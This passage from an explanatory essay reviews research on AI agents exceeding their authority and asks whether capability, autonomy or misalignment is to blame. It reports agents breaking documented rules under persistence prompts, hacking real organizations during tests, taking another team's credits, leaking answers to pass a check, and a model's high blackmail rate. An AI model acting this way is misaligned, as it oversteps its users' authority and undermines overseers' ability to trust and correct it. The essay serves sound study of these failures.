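According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. But a list of incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured one kind of misbehaviour more systematically. The researchers, most of them at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, tested how often agents did things their users hadn't authorised.

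They describe the authority a user gives an agent as a contract with three parts:

$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O})$$

Here $I$ is the user's instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of criteria for completing the task, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a list of actions outside the agent's authority. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any action in $\mathcal{O}$, whether or not it completes the task or causes harm. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

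The researchers started with 44 real cases and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel, finance and health care. They ran each task with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. They tested each model at two levels of reasoning effort and with three scaffolds, which gave 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The test environment didn't block the forbidden actions, but an agent could always complete its task without them. It could also ask a simulated user questions.

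Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Another AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its verdicts on authority.

The researchers also compared pairs of tasks that differed in one respect. In 91 pairs, the forbidden action caused direct harm in one version but not in the other. In 87 pairs, one version contained a malicious instruction planted in the agent's surroundings, while the other contained only an ordinary pressure. SmarterArticles' examples of such pressures are a vague instruction and something tempting just outside the task. The table shows how often agents exceeded their authority.

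| Version of the task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM 5.3 | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 16.1% | 16.3% | 17.9% | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| No direct harm | 16.8% | 16.8% | 24.4% | 25.3% | 20.8% |
| Malicious instruction | 11.7% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 24.9% | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressure | 18.4% | 25.1% | 21.6% | 28.7% | 23.5% |

The overall difference between harmful and harmless actions could easily be due to chance. The difference between malicious instructions and ordinary pressure is much less likely to be, and it went in the same direction for all four models. Developers could therefore miss much of the problem if they test only whether an agent resists attackers, or if they look only for harmful results, since 36.6% of the runs in which agents exceeded their authority involved tasks without direct harm.

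Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how many tasks a combination completed and how often it exceeded its authority. This is limited evidence about capability, because three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, leaving little difference in success to compare. The rate of exceeding authority was almost the same with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%).

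Agents exceeded their authority even on tasks they failed to complete. In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to search its workspace for a sales target or similar figure for the quarter. It searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after accounting for the model, scaffold, reasoning effort and subject of the task. This suggests that lower autonomy helps, but the agents chose when to ask. Some tasks may have made the limits of the agent's authority clearer, making it both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep.

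The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already exceeded their authority and deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so the 19.2% doesn't estimate how often this happens in everyday use. On the other hand, the test counted only the actions on each task's list, so it may have missed others. Each run also had a five-minute limit, far less than the weekend the manager gave the cloud agent.

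### Whether these agents went "rogue"

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed with the many headlines that said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Scientific American. On this view, the agents' behaviour followed from their objective and permissions. OpenAI had asked them to break into software, reduced their safeguards and given them tasks that might have been impossible. Its training had also unintentionally rewarded similar cheating. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) also calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues.

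This view fits the email incident well. Yue gave the agent the power to delete messages, and the rule against using it had apparently vanished. The view fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because OpenAI had not given the agents permission to use the internet, and some of them recognised that they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because the attack might solve the task. Other agents in the same tests refused to join in, so the objective and the set-up can't fully explain what the attacking agents did.

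Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is accurate if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that a model developed malicious goals of its own. That seems the most sensible position. Woodward is right that the agents were still trying to do well on a test, but breaking into another company was not an acceptable way to do it.

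Anthropic's account of its security incidents shows how an agent can stay on task and still be misaligned. In July the company disclosed that three of its models had compromised the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. It also found recklessness, which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

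The disagreement matters because each view suggests a different remedy. If the set-up invited the behaviour, developers should isolate their tests better and give clearer instructions. Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motivations will find new holes. OpenAI is trying both approaches by isolating its tests more strictly and training models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is impossible.

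## Why the three factors cannot be separated cleanly

Developers could choose between these remedies more easily if they knew how much the agents' capability, autonomy and misalignment each contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody has worked this out, and more data about the attack might not settle it, because the three factors partly depend on one another, a test of one usually also measures another, and training often changes two at once.

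### Inability or a wrong aim

An agent needs skill to act alone for long. A company can give a weak agent administrator rights for a whole weekend, but the agent won't do much with them if it gets stuck repeating its fourth command. Records of real use therefore contain few incapable agents that worked unsupervised for days, which makes it hard to see what effect autonomy has without capability.

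Misalignment can also be hard to distinguish from a lack of skill. Suppose the manager tells the cloud agent to keep the backups and it deletes them. It may not have recognised the folder as a backup, or it may have recognised it but prioritised reducing the bill. If the agent is weak, the first explanation is quite plausible. If it has just rewritten half the website's code without a mistake, the second looks more likely, even though it deleted the same files in both cases.

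*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) shows how inability can be mistaken for a wrong aim. The researchers tested whether agents could work out what a project required from the available evidence, and some small open models scored close to zero. The researchers examined 18 failed runs by Qwen and Gemma models, and 14 of them ended with the agent repeating the same command or filling its context window by rereading files. The scores measured "a capability floor", because these agents broke down before their aims could affect the result. Failures by more capable agents were harder to interpret. In a quarter of all the failed runs examined, the agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own and kept defending it.

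Explaining a capable agent's behaviour often requires knowing what it believed. Anthropic had to work this out when its models attacked real companies during security exercises. Some models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It later edited the evidence the models saw and reran them from points partway through the incidents. If a false belief had caused an attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it.

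Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer signs that the environment was real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Even this method doesn't fully separate belief from aim. Anthropic took the tool outputs seen by the copy of Mythos 5 that carried out the attack and showed them to other copies, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but its pursuit of the task seems to have biased its reading, so a mistake about the facts can be a symptom of misalignment.

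### What a test score mixes together

A capability score is accurate only if the model made an honest attempt. The score will be too low if the model holds back and too high if it cheats. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) gives an example of cheating. A model had to write a program that predicted numbers from data, and it left the correct answers in the program's input. The program's error was almost zero, but when Shen hid the answers, it could no longer predict anything.

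Conversely, alignment scores partly reflect how well a model understands the situation. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on various safety tests followed general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated the correlation between these scores and the models' scores on each safety test, where higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% would mean that both scores ranked the models in the same order.

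| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the average correlation between the capability tests was 67.5%. A high score on ETHICS therefore largely reflected a model's capability. This makes sense because the test measures whether a model can recognise what is wrong, which a capable but dishonest model could also do.

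The last two tests measure what models tend to do, but their results also correlated with capability. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The models in the study are now old and the correlations may have changed, but there is still no reason to assume that the results of a behaviour test are independent of capability.

Researchers have since tried to measure propensity more directly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses questions so easy that lack of ability should rarely explain a wrong answer. One example offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. An overly cautious model will take the certain $10, and a reckless one will gamble on the $500.

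More capability normally helps, whereas a tendency such as caution can be too strong or too weak. The researchers express this by multiplying two curves:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the model will probably choose well. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. If the range has no upper limit, the second curve drops out and the formula reduces to a standard formula for capability.

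Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to strengthen or weaken tendencies such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue in models from six families, and their method detected the shifts. Estimates from one set of questions also predicted behaviour on others, and the best predictions used both capability and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides materials for measuring a wider range of tendencies. It's still unclear how well a preference on an easy multiple-choice question predicts behaviour at turn 900 of a difficult job.

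Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested agents on longer tasks. They removed a necessary detail from each user's instruction and put it somewhere the agent would probably look, next to an irrelevant instruction. An agent's score for "task alignment" was

$$T = U \times R$$

where $U$ is how often it completed the task after seeing the necessary detail, and $R$ is how often it ignored the irrelevant instruction after seeing it. To reduce the influence of capability, $U$ counted only tasks that the agent could complete when given full instructions.

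GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were almost equally capable, completing 73% and 70% of the original tasks, but their alignment scores were 23% and 72%. Although GPT-5.5 made better use of the necessary details, it followed the irrelevant instructions about 73% of the time, compared with 6% for Claude.

This is good evidence that capability and the behaviour measured here can vary independently. It is less certain that the difference is one of aims, because an agent that creates a useless file after reading an instruction in a code comment may lack the skill to judge what its user wants.

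### Training that strengthens both

Shen's main experiments show how training can improve an agent's work while worsening its conduct. A small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, had to complete computing jobs using its own machine and requests to an outside service. Its instructions limited the number of requests, but nothing enforced the limit, and extra requests let it do more work. Shen trained one version with rewards for work alone, and another with rewards for work and a penalty for any violation. The table gives the amount of work on a scale from 0 to 1.

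| | Before training | Rewarded for work only | Penalised for violations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with a generous limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Work done with a tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Runs that broke the tight limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |

The model rewarded only for work became better at its job even when it had plenty of requests, so the improvement was real. It also became almost three times as likely to break a tight limit on requests. A developer who tested it only with the generous limit would have seen the improvement but not the greater tendency to break limits.

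In one experiment, the model learned to break the rules even though doing so earned it more in only a quarter of the training tasks. After enough training, it broke the limit and earned more than any honest strategy could in 97.9% of its test runs.

The last column shows that better work doesn't have to bring more violations. With a penalty, the model kept most of its improvement under the generous limit and broke the tight one less often than before training. But this worked on tasks where software could detect every violation. It would be much harder to write a program that detects every action an agent's manager would object to. When Shen added the penalty only after a model had learned to break the rules, the penalty removed only part of the habit.

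Shen rewarded output, not persistence. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied persistence directly in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, although they produced it with prompts instead of training. They told agents to finish the task and reminded them up to six times if the agents tried to stop early. On a set of hard optimisation problems, solution quality rose from 0.628 to 0.780.

The researchers then gave agents tasks they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. In one, an agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit, which meant deleting records the company was legally required to keep. The persistence prompts raised the share of runs with a violation from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) likewise reports that the persistence that makes long-running models useful gives them more opportunities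 to take unwanted actions.

Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain most such violations. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models with similar prompts, and almost all the violations came after the agent had seen the rule. In most of the runs examined, the agent had even written the rule down.

Persistence is hard to assign to any one factor. A persistent agent is more capable because it finishes more tasks, and more autonomous because it works longer before going back to its user. If it also keeps working when it should stop, its persistence is a form of misalignment.

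### Dividing up the blame

Even perfect measurements might not show how much each factor contributed. Suppose that capability, autonomy and misalignment each have a score between 0 and 1, and that the rate of incidents is their product:

$$\text{rate} = c \times a \times m$$

If all three scores rise from 0.1 to 0.5, the rate goes from 0.001 to 0.125. The share of the increase due to capability depends on the order in which the scores rise.

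| When capability rises | Rate before | Rate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Second | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Last | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.100 |

Greater capability multiplies the incident rate by five, whatever order the three factors rise in. But it adds 25 times as much to the rate if it rises last as if it rises first, so no single share of the increase can be attributed to it. A developer could therefore say that greater capability made incidents five times as common, but not that it caused a particular percentage of them.

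We also can't assign each factor a share of the incidents by asking how many would have been prevented if that factor hadn't increased. Returning capability to 0.1 would cut the final rate from 0.125 to 0.025, preventing 80% of incidents, and returning autonomy or misalignment to 0.1 would do the same. The three percentages add up to 240% because many incidents depended on all three factors, so any one of the changes would have prevented them and they are counted more than once.

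Averaging over all possible orders of the factors gives each one a third, but this split is a convention. It may be a fair way to divide a bill between three companies, but it does not show what would happen if a developer changed one factor.

The model is only illustrative, and nobody has measured the three factors on scales like these. If the rate were the average of the three scores instead of their product, it would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and each factor would add 0.133, a third of the increase, in any order. But that model would wrongly predict incidents from an agent with terrible aims and no skills or permissions. The product is also flawed, because it predicts no incidents when misalignment is zero, although a well-meaning agent can still delete the wrong folder. People also tend to give more capable agents more autonomy, which can make it unclear whether capability or autonomy is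 to blame for an incident.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment with five models. The experiment varied whether an agent's summary of its earlier work left out the limits on what it was allowed to do, and whether a forbidden action was possible. The table shows how often agents took an unauthorised action that had a real effect in the simulated environment, with 300 runs for each combination.

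| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still visible | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits left out | 0% | 55.0% |

The zeros were inevitable, since an agent can't do something impossible. Leaving out the limits therefore made no difference when the forbidden action was impossible, but added 45.7 percentage points when it was possible. Ying and colleagues also report an average effect of 22.8 points, which is halfway between the two and describes neither case.

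The factors in the experiment differ somewhat from those discussed here. Making the action possible resembles giving an agent broader permissions, and leaving out the limits resembles what apparently happened to the agent that deleted emails. Neither changed the model's aims. Still, the experiment shows that the interaction between causes can be large in practice, and such an interaction makes it meaningless to assign each cause an exact share.

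### The case for keeping them apart

The factors can still be distinct, just as a rectangle's length and width are distinct even though its area can't be divided between them. The best-known argument for treating capability and aims as separate is the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent agent could care only about the size of a cloud bill, and becoming more intelligent wouldn't by itself make it care about backups.

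The thesis is plausible as a claim about which agents are possible, and it is a good reason not to expect greater capability alone to fix misalignment. But it can't be used to predict which agents training will produce. Rewarding Shen's model only for work made it more productive but also led it to break more rules, even though the version with the penalty became more productive without doing so.

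Separating the factors also makes arguments easier to check. In a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the case for catastrophe into a series of premises, including that people will be able to build sufficiently capable systems and that aligning those systems will be difficult. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, so the premises don't have to be independent.

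*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly separates the claim that people will deploy many misaligned agents from the claim that such agents would probably disempower humanity. There is a gap between these claims if the first is true only of mild misalignment, because the second needs a much more serious kind. For example, an agent that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is technically misaligned but poses little threat.

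Aguirre places AI systems on two axes, one for autonomy and one for the type of alignment. An obedient system does what its user wants, while a "sovereign" one is driven mainly by its own goals, even if those goals are good for humanity. He describes the axes as "not entirely independent", because autonomous systems tend to be sovereign. Obedience and autonomy are in tension, presumably because an agent that works alone for weeks gets few orders to obey. But Aguirre thinks exceptions to this pattern could be very useful, and he wants developers to build powerful tools that don't combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

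### Capable AI without agency

A 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would test this kind of separation. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. It could help scientists with research or check what an agent was about to do. In the cloud example, it might estimate a 90% chance that deleting a folder would destroy the only copy of some records, and leave the decision to the manager. If such a system could match the best agents at everything except acting, people could have capability without autonomy.

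Critics reply that useful tools tend to become agents. If the manager follows nearly all of the system's advice, she will eventually want software that carries it out for her, especially if a competitor already uses such software. As with any language model, turning the system into an agent may take little more than a scaffold that runs its suggestions.

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a hypothetical model that only answers questions. When someone asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, the model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it to write code for each one, and runs the code. Anyone who ran this program would have created an agent. The model wouldn't need a hidden desire to act, because the program was a good answer to the question.

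In the essay, the person reads the program and decides not to run it. Any account of what would have happened if they had run it, including the program improving itself until it became dangerous, is speculation. The person's decision shows that having a human decide whether to act on a model's advice can work as a safeguard, but only as long as everyone with access to the model makes the same choice.

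The essay's broader claim is that strong optimisation is dangerous with or without an agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem partly supports this, since it needs only that something maximises an incomplete measure. A program that simply printed the cheapest set-up for the company's cloud account would also leave out the backups. If the manager followed the printout without checking it, she would lose the backups just as if an agent had deleted them.

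The objection that autonomy is mostly a distraction is fair if the word means a mysterious inner quality that a machine either has or lacks, but much weaker if it means how much an agent does before a person checks it. For example, a trading system could break the law while doing exactly what its owners asked, even with someone glancing over its trades each day. Arguing about whether the system was truly autonomous would then distract from the careless instruction and the careless review.

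Lee and colleagues found that agents broke rules less often when a user questioned their actions. They gave three open models a simulated user who responded at each stage of the work. The agent broke a rule in 65.3% of runs when the user expressed trust and told it to carry on, and in 41.7% when the user asked why it had taken its last action. The models, tasks and persistence prompts were the same in both cases.

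### Changing one factor at a time

Experiments like this one show what happens when developers change autonomy and leave other things alone, but they can't establish what share of past incidents autonomy caused. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used the same approach with programming agents that faced obstacles they had no legitimate way to remove. The runs in each of 4,271 pairs differed only in whether the agent had a tool for handing the task to a person. The tool reduced the share of runs with unsafe requests, such as attempts to guess a password, from 3.89% to 0.68%.

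*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) applied the method more broadly. The researchers gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent had to stop a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short, and the shortcut was to take another team's credits without the required approval. The researchers created eight versions of each task and recorded separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it took the shortcut.

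Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). When the official procedure was open, they completed 98.9% of the tasks, so inability had little effect on those results. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of runs with a shortcut from 4 to 37 out of 210. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. In the budget task with the procedure blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

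Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that capability still affects the results when the procedure is blocked, because taking the shortcut requires some skill. An agent that tried to get around the block and failed might look as well behaved as one that never tried.

Capability is harder to vary on its own than autonomy. An engineer can change an agent's permissions without changing the model, but if she replaces the model with a more capable one, the agent's aims will probably change too. She can compare models of nearly equal capability, as Mavali and colleagues did, or one model before and after a particular kind of training, as Shen did. Neither comparison is perfect, but both are more informative than comparing last year's agent with this year's when the model, permissions and tasks have all changed.

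It also helps to report the exact combination tested, including the model, the scaffold, the permissions, the task and how closely a person was watching, because changing one part can change the result. Lee and colleagues found that one commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna, never broke a rule without the persistence prompts. With the prompts, it broke rules in 27.1% of runs when no user was present and in 2.1% when a user questioned its actions. The 27.1% is an average over three tasks. The model broke the rules in 69% of runs when it had to shrink the store of records, but never when it had to release software without approval.

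## Whether agents fail erratically or consistently

An agent that breaks a rule in half of its runs may break it half the time on every task, or every time on half of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna's 27.1% was closer to the second pattern, since most of it came from one task. Consistent failures are easier to predict. If the cloud agent deletes the backups in every run, the engineer can find out with a single trial and lock them, but if it deletes them in one run out of ten, a single trial will usually miss the problem.

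### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to separate consistent failure from erratic failure. Suppose the manager wants the bill cut by exactly 20%, and three agents each do the job many times on identical copies of the account. Agent A always cuts it by 30%. Agent B cuts it by 10% in half of its runs and by 30% in the other half. Agent C cuts it by 25% or 35%, equally often. The error of a run is the square of the difference, in percentage points, between the cut and the target.

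| Agent | Average cut | Bias² | Variance | Average error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 20% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 30% | 100 | 25 | 125 | 0.2 |

Bias is the distance between an agent's average result and the target. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual results and its own average. If $f$ is the result of a run and $y$ is the target, the two always add up to the whole error:

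$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(f-y)^2\right]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\left(\mathbb{E}[f]-y\right)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Agents A and B are equally wrong on average, but the manager can correct A by asking for a smaller cut, while no change to the request would fix B.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the last column of the table error-incoherence. For a set of tasks, they add up the variance on all of them and divide by the total error:

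$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

A value of 0 means the agent makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means its errors cancel out on average. Statisticians traditionally use the decomposition to study what happens when they retrain a model on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead ran one trained model many times on the same task, which is closer to how companies use agents.

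### Why a better agent can look more erratic

Many tasks have only two outcomes, success (scored 1) and failure (scored 0). For example, one agent might always fail at such a task, a second might succeed at it half the time, and a third might succeed nine times in ten.

| Success rate | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
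| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In every row the error-incoherence equals the success rate, and this is no coincidence. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, its average score is $p$ and the target is 1. Its squared bias is therefore $(1-p)^2$, its variance is $p(1-p)$, and its error is $1-p$. Dividing variance by error gives

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

for any agent that sometimes fails. The third agent fails a fifth as often as the second, and its results vary less, yet it has a much higher error-incoherence. A better agent looks more incoherent here by arithmetic alone.

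The score also doesn't reflect how the agent fails. The third agent's error-incoherence is 0.9 whether it deletes the backups every time it fails or makes a different mistake each time.

This result carries over only partly to the measures in *The Hot Mess of AI*. It holds exactly for each unit test in the paper's programming tasks, which is an automatic check that a piece of code either passes or fails. But the paper combines many tests, and the combined figure also depends on how the failures are spread across them. Suppose an agent always fails five tests and passes another five half the time. Its error-incoherence is 1.25 divided by 7.5, or about 0.17. If a better version always passes the second five, the figure drops to 0, because the only remaining failures are consistent. Improvement can therefore move the combined figure in either direction.

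The multiple-choice results differ more. If a model picks one of four answers and we measure squared error, the result depends on which wrong answers it picks. A model that is always wrong has an error-incoherence of 0 if it always picks the same wrong answer, and a third if it spreads its choices evenly over all three. In the paper's main results for commercial models, the models gave a probability for each option instead of picking one, and the researchers used a penalty that grows as the probability of the right answer shrinks. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 90% in every run would have some error but no variance, so its error-incoherence would be 0 rather than 0.9.

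### Longer runs and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues asked whether advanced AI will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench Verified (500 real programming problems). They also asked the models safety questions, such as whether they would accept being switched off.

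The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they ran the model three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. To check whether 30 answers were enough, they collected 100 per question from o3-mini on GPQA, and found that the average bias and variance settled after around 30. This result applies to averages over many questions, and 30 runs can easily miss a rare answer to a particular question.

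When the researchers grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on every kind of task. On programming problems, it also rose with the number of actions. Safety questions without fixed answer options had no single target from which to measure bias, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied in meaning. This variation also generally rose with reasoning length. In one extreme example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to a question about being disconnected almost every time the researchers asked it.

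Differences in accuracy don't easily explain this. The models were less accurate on questions that made them reason longer. In the simple case, lower accuracy means lower error-incoherence, but the measured error-incoherence rose.

Difficulty could still be the cause, since a model may both reason longer and guess more when a question is hard. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning. The answers with more reasoning had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. They found the same when they split programming runs by the number of actions. They didn't test a mechanism, but they note that variance tends to build up over a run unless something corrects it.

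By contrast, raising the reasoning budget, which controls how much a model may reason before it answers, improved accuracy. It also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The erratic runs were therefore the ones that happened to go on for a long time, which suggests that a long run may partly be a symptom of confusion. For example, a cloud agent that can't work out what a server is for may check it again and again, then make an arbitrary choice.

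### Larger models and averaged answers

Model size had a mixed effect. On the easiest MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose as model size increased, but that trend was noisy. Results were similar for Google's Gemma 3 models, while Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

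The rise on hard questions may partly result from how error-incoherence is calculated. A small model that always picks the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0, and that figure can only go up once the model sometimes answers correctly. The fall on easy questions is harder to explain this way, because the larger models became both more accurate and more consistent in their errors.

Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial test of whether models first learn the right goal or first learn to pursue a goal reliably. They trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. They then started each model from 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps on its own.

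Larger models ended closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. On average they headed for the right place, and most of their remaining error was scatter. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow it over many steps.

This is good evidence about imitation, but it bears only loosely on misalignment. Every training example showed an optimiser heading for the right point, so the models had no wrong goal to learn. They also always chose their most likely output, so the scatter came from the different starting points, whereas in the other experiments it came from repeating the same task.

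Averaging several answers made errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging $E$ answers divides the variance by $E$ but doesn't change the bias. If squared bias and variance both start at 0.25, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.025, and error-incoherence falls from 0.5 to about 0.09.

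Averaging can't remove the remaining errors. An engineer could ask ten copies of the cloud agent what to delete and approve only what most of them suggest. This would protect the backups from a mistake that one copy made, but not from a plan that all ten shared. Hägele and colleagues point out that voting like this also works only before anyone acts, because an agent usually can't undo its actions and try again.

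### When the objective is wrong

All these tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues believe that badly specified objectives played no meaningful part in them, and they divide bias in two to show what this leaves out:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part of bias is how far the model's average behaviour departs from the objective it was trained on. The second is how far that objective departs from what people intended. Suppose developers train the cloud agent to make the bill as small as possible but forget to protect the backups. A clumsy agent might delete them in some runs and overlook them in others. An agent that pursued the objective perfectly would delete them every time. Its variance and the first part of its bias would be zero, so all of its error would come from the second part. Hägele and colleagues worry that this would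 happen as models become more capable, and therefore want more research on reward hacking and badly chosen goals.

Some models have already failed consistently under pressure. If we count a run without blackmail as a success, Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate in Anthropic's experiment gives an error-incoherence of only 0.04. The scenario was contrived, but the figure shows that we can't assume the results from exam questions hold when a model's instructions conflict with what people want.

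### What critics of the measure said

The paper quickly drew criticism on LessWrong. RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects first to the word "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests an agent that can't pursue a plan. The Hot Mess paper uses it to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, even though it would hardly ever make a serious error. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

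One of the paper's researchers replied that the term had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", although the conference's listing of *The Hot Mess of AI* still has the older word.

RobertM also argues that the results on model size lean the other way, since the larger Gemma 3 models were more consistent in their errors on four of five groups of questions. Another of the researchers answered that two of the paper's three settings showed a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But neither of these settings tested ordinary language models. One was the artificial optimiser, and the other was a survey in which a few people ranked animals, organisations, AI models and famous humans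 by intelligence while others ranked them by coherence. Hägele and colleagues' revised blog post calls the relationship "inconsistent", which fairly describes the evidence.

The two sides also disagreed about deceptive models, which pursue a hidden goal and behave well until they can act on it. RobertM says that the paper rules them out by assumption. The researcher replied that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about something people don't want. That would be true if the measurements included occasions when the model acts on its goal. But a deceptive model may have no reason to answer a science exam dishonestly, and its error-incoherence would then reflect only its honest mistakes. The revised blog post acknowledges that the method limits what can be measured about hidden objectives.

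Another reader pointed out that varying one's behaviour can be the best strategy. A good rock, paper, scissors player chooses at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. If a test counted only one of the three moves as correct, this player would look highly erratic. The objection matters little for exam questions, but it could matter for an agent that competes with others or has to explore.

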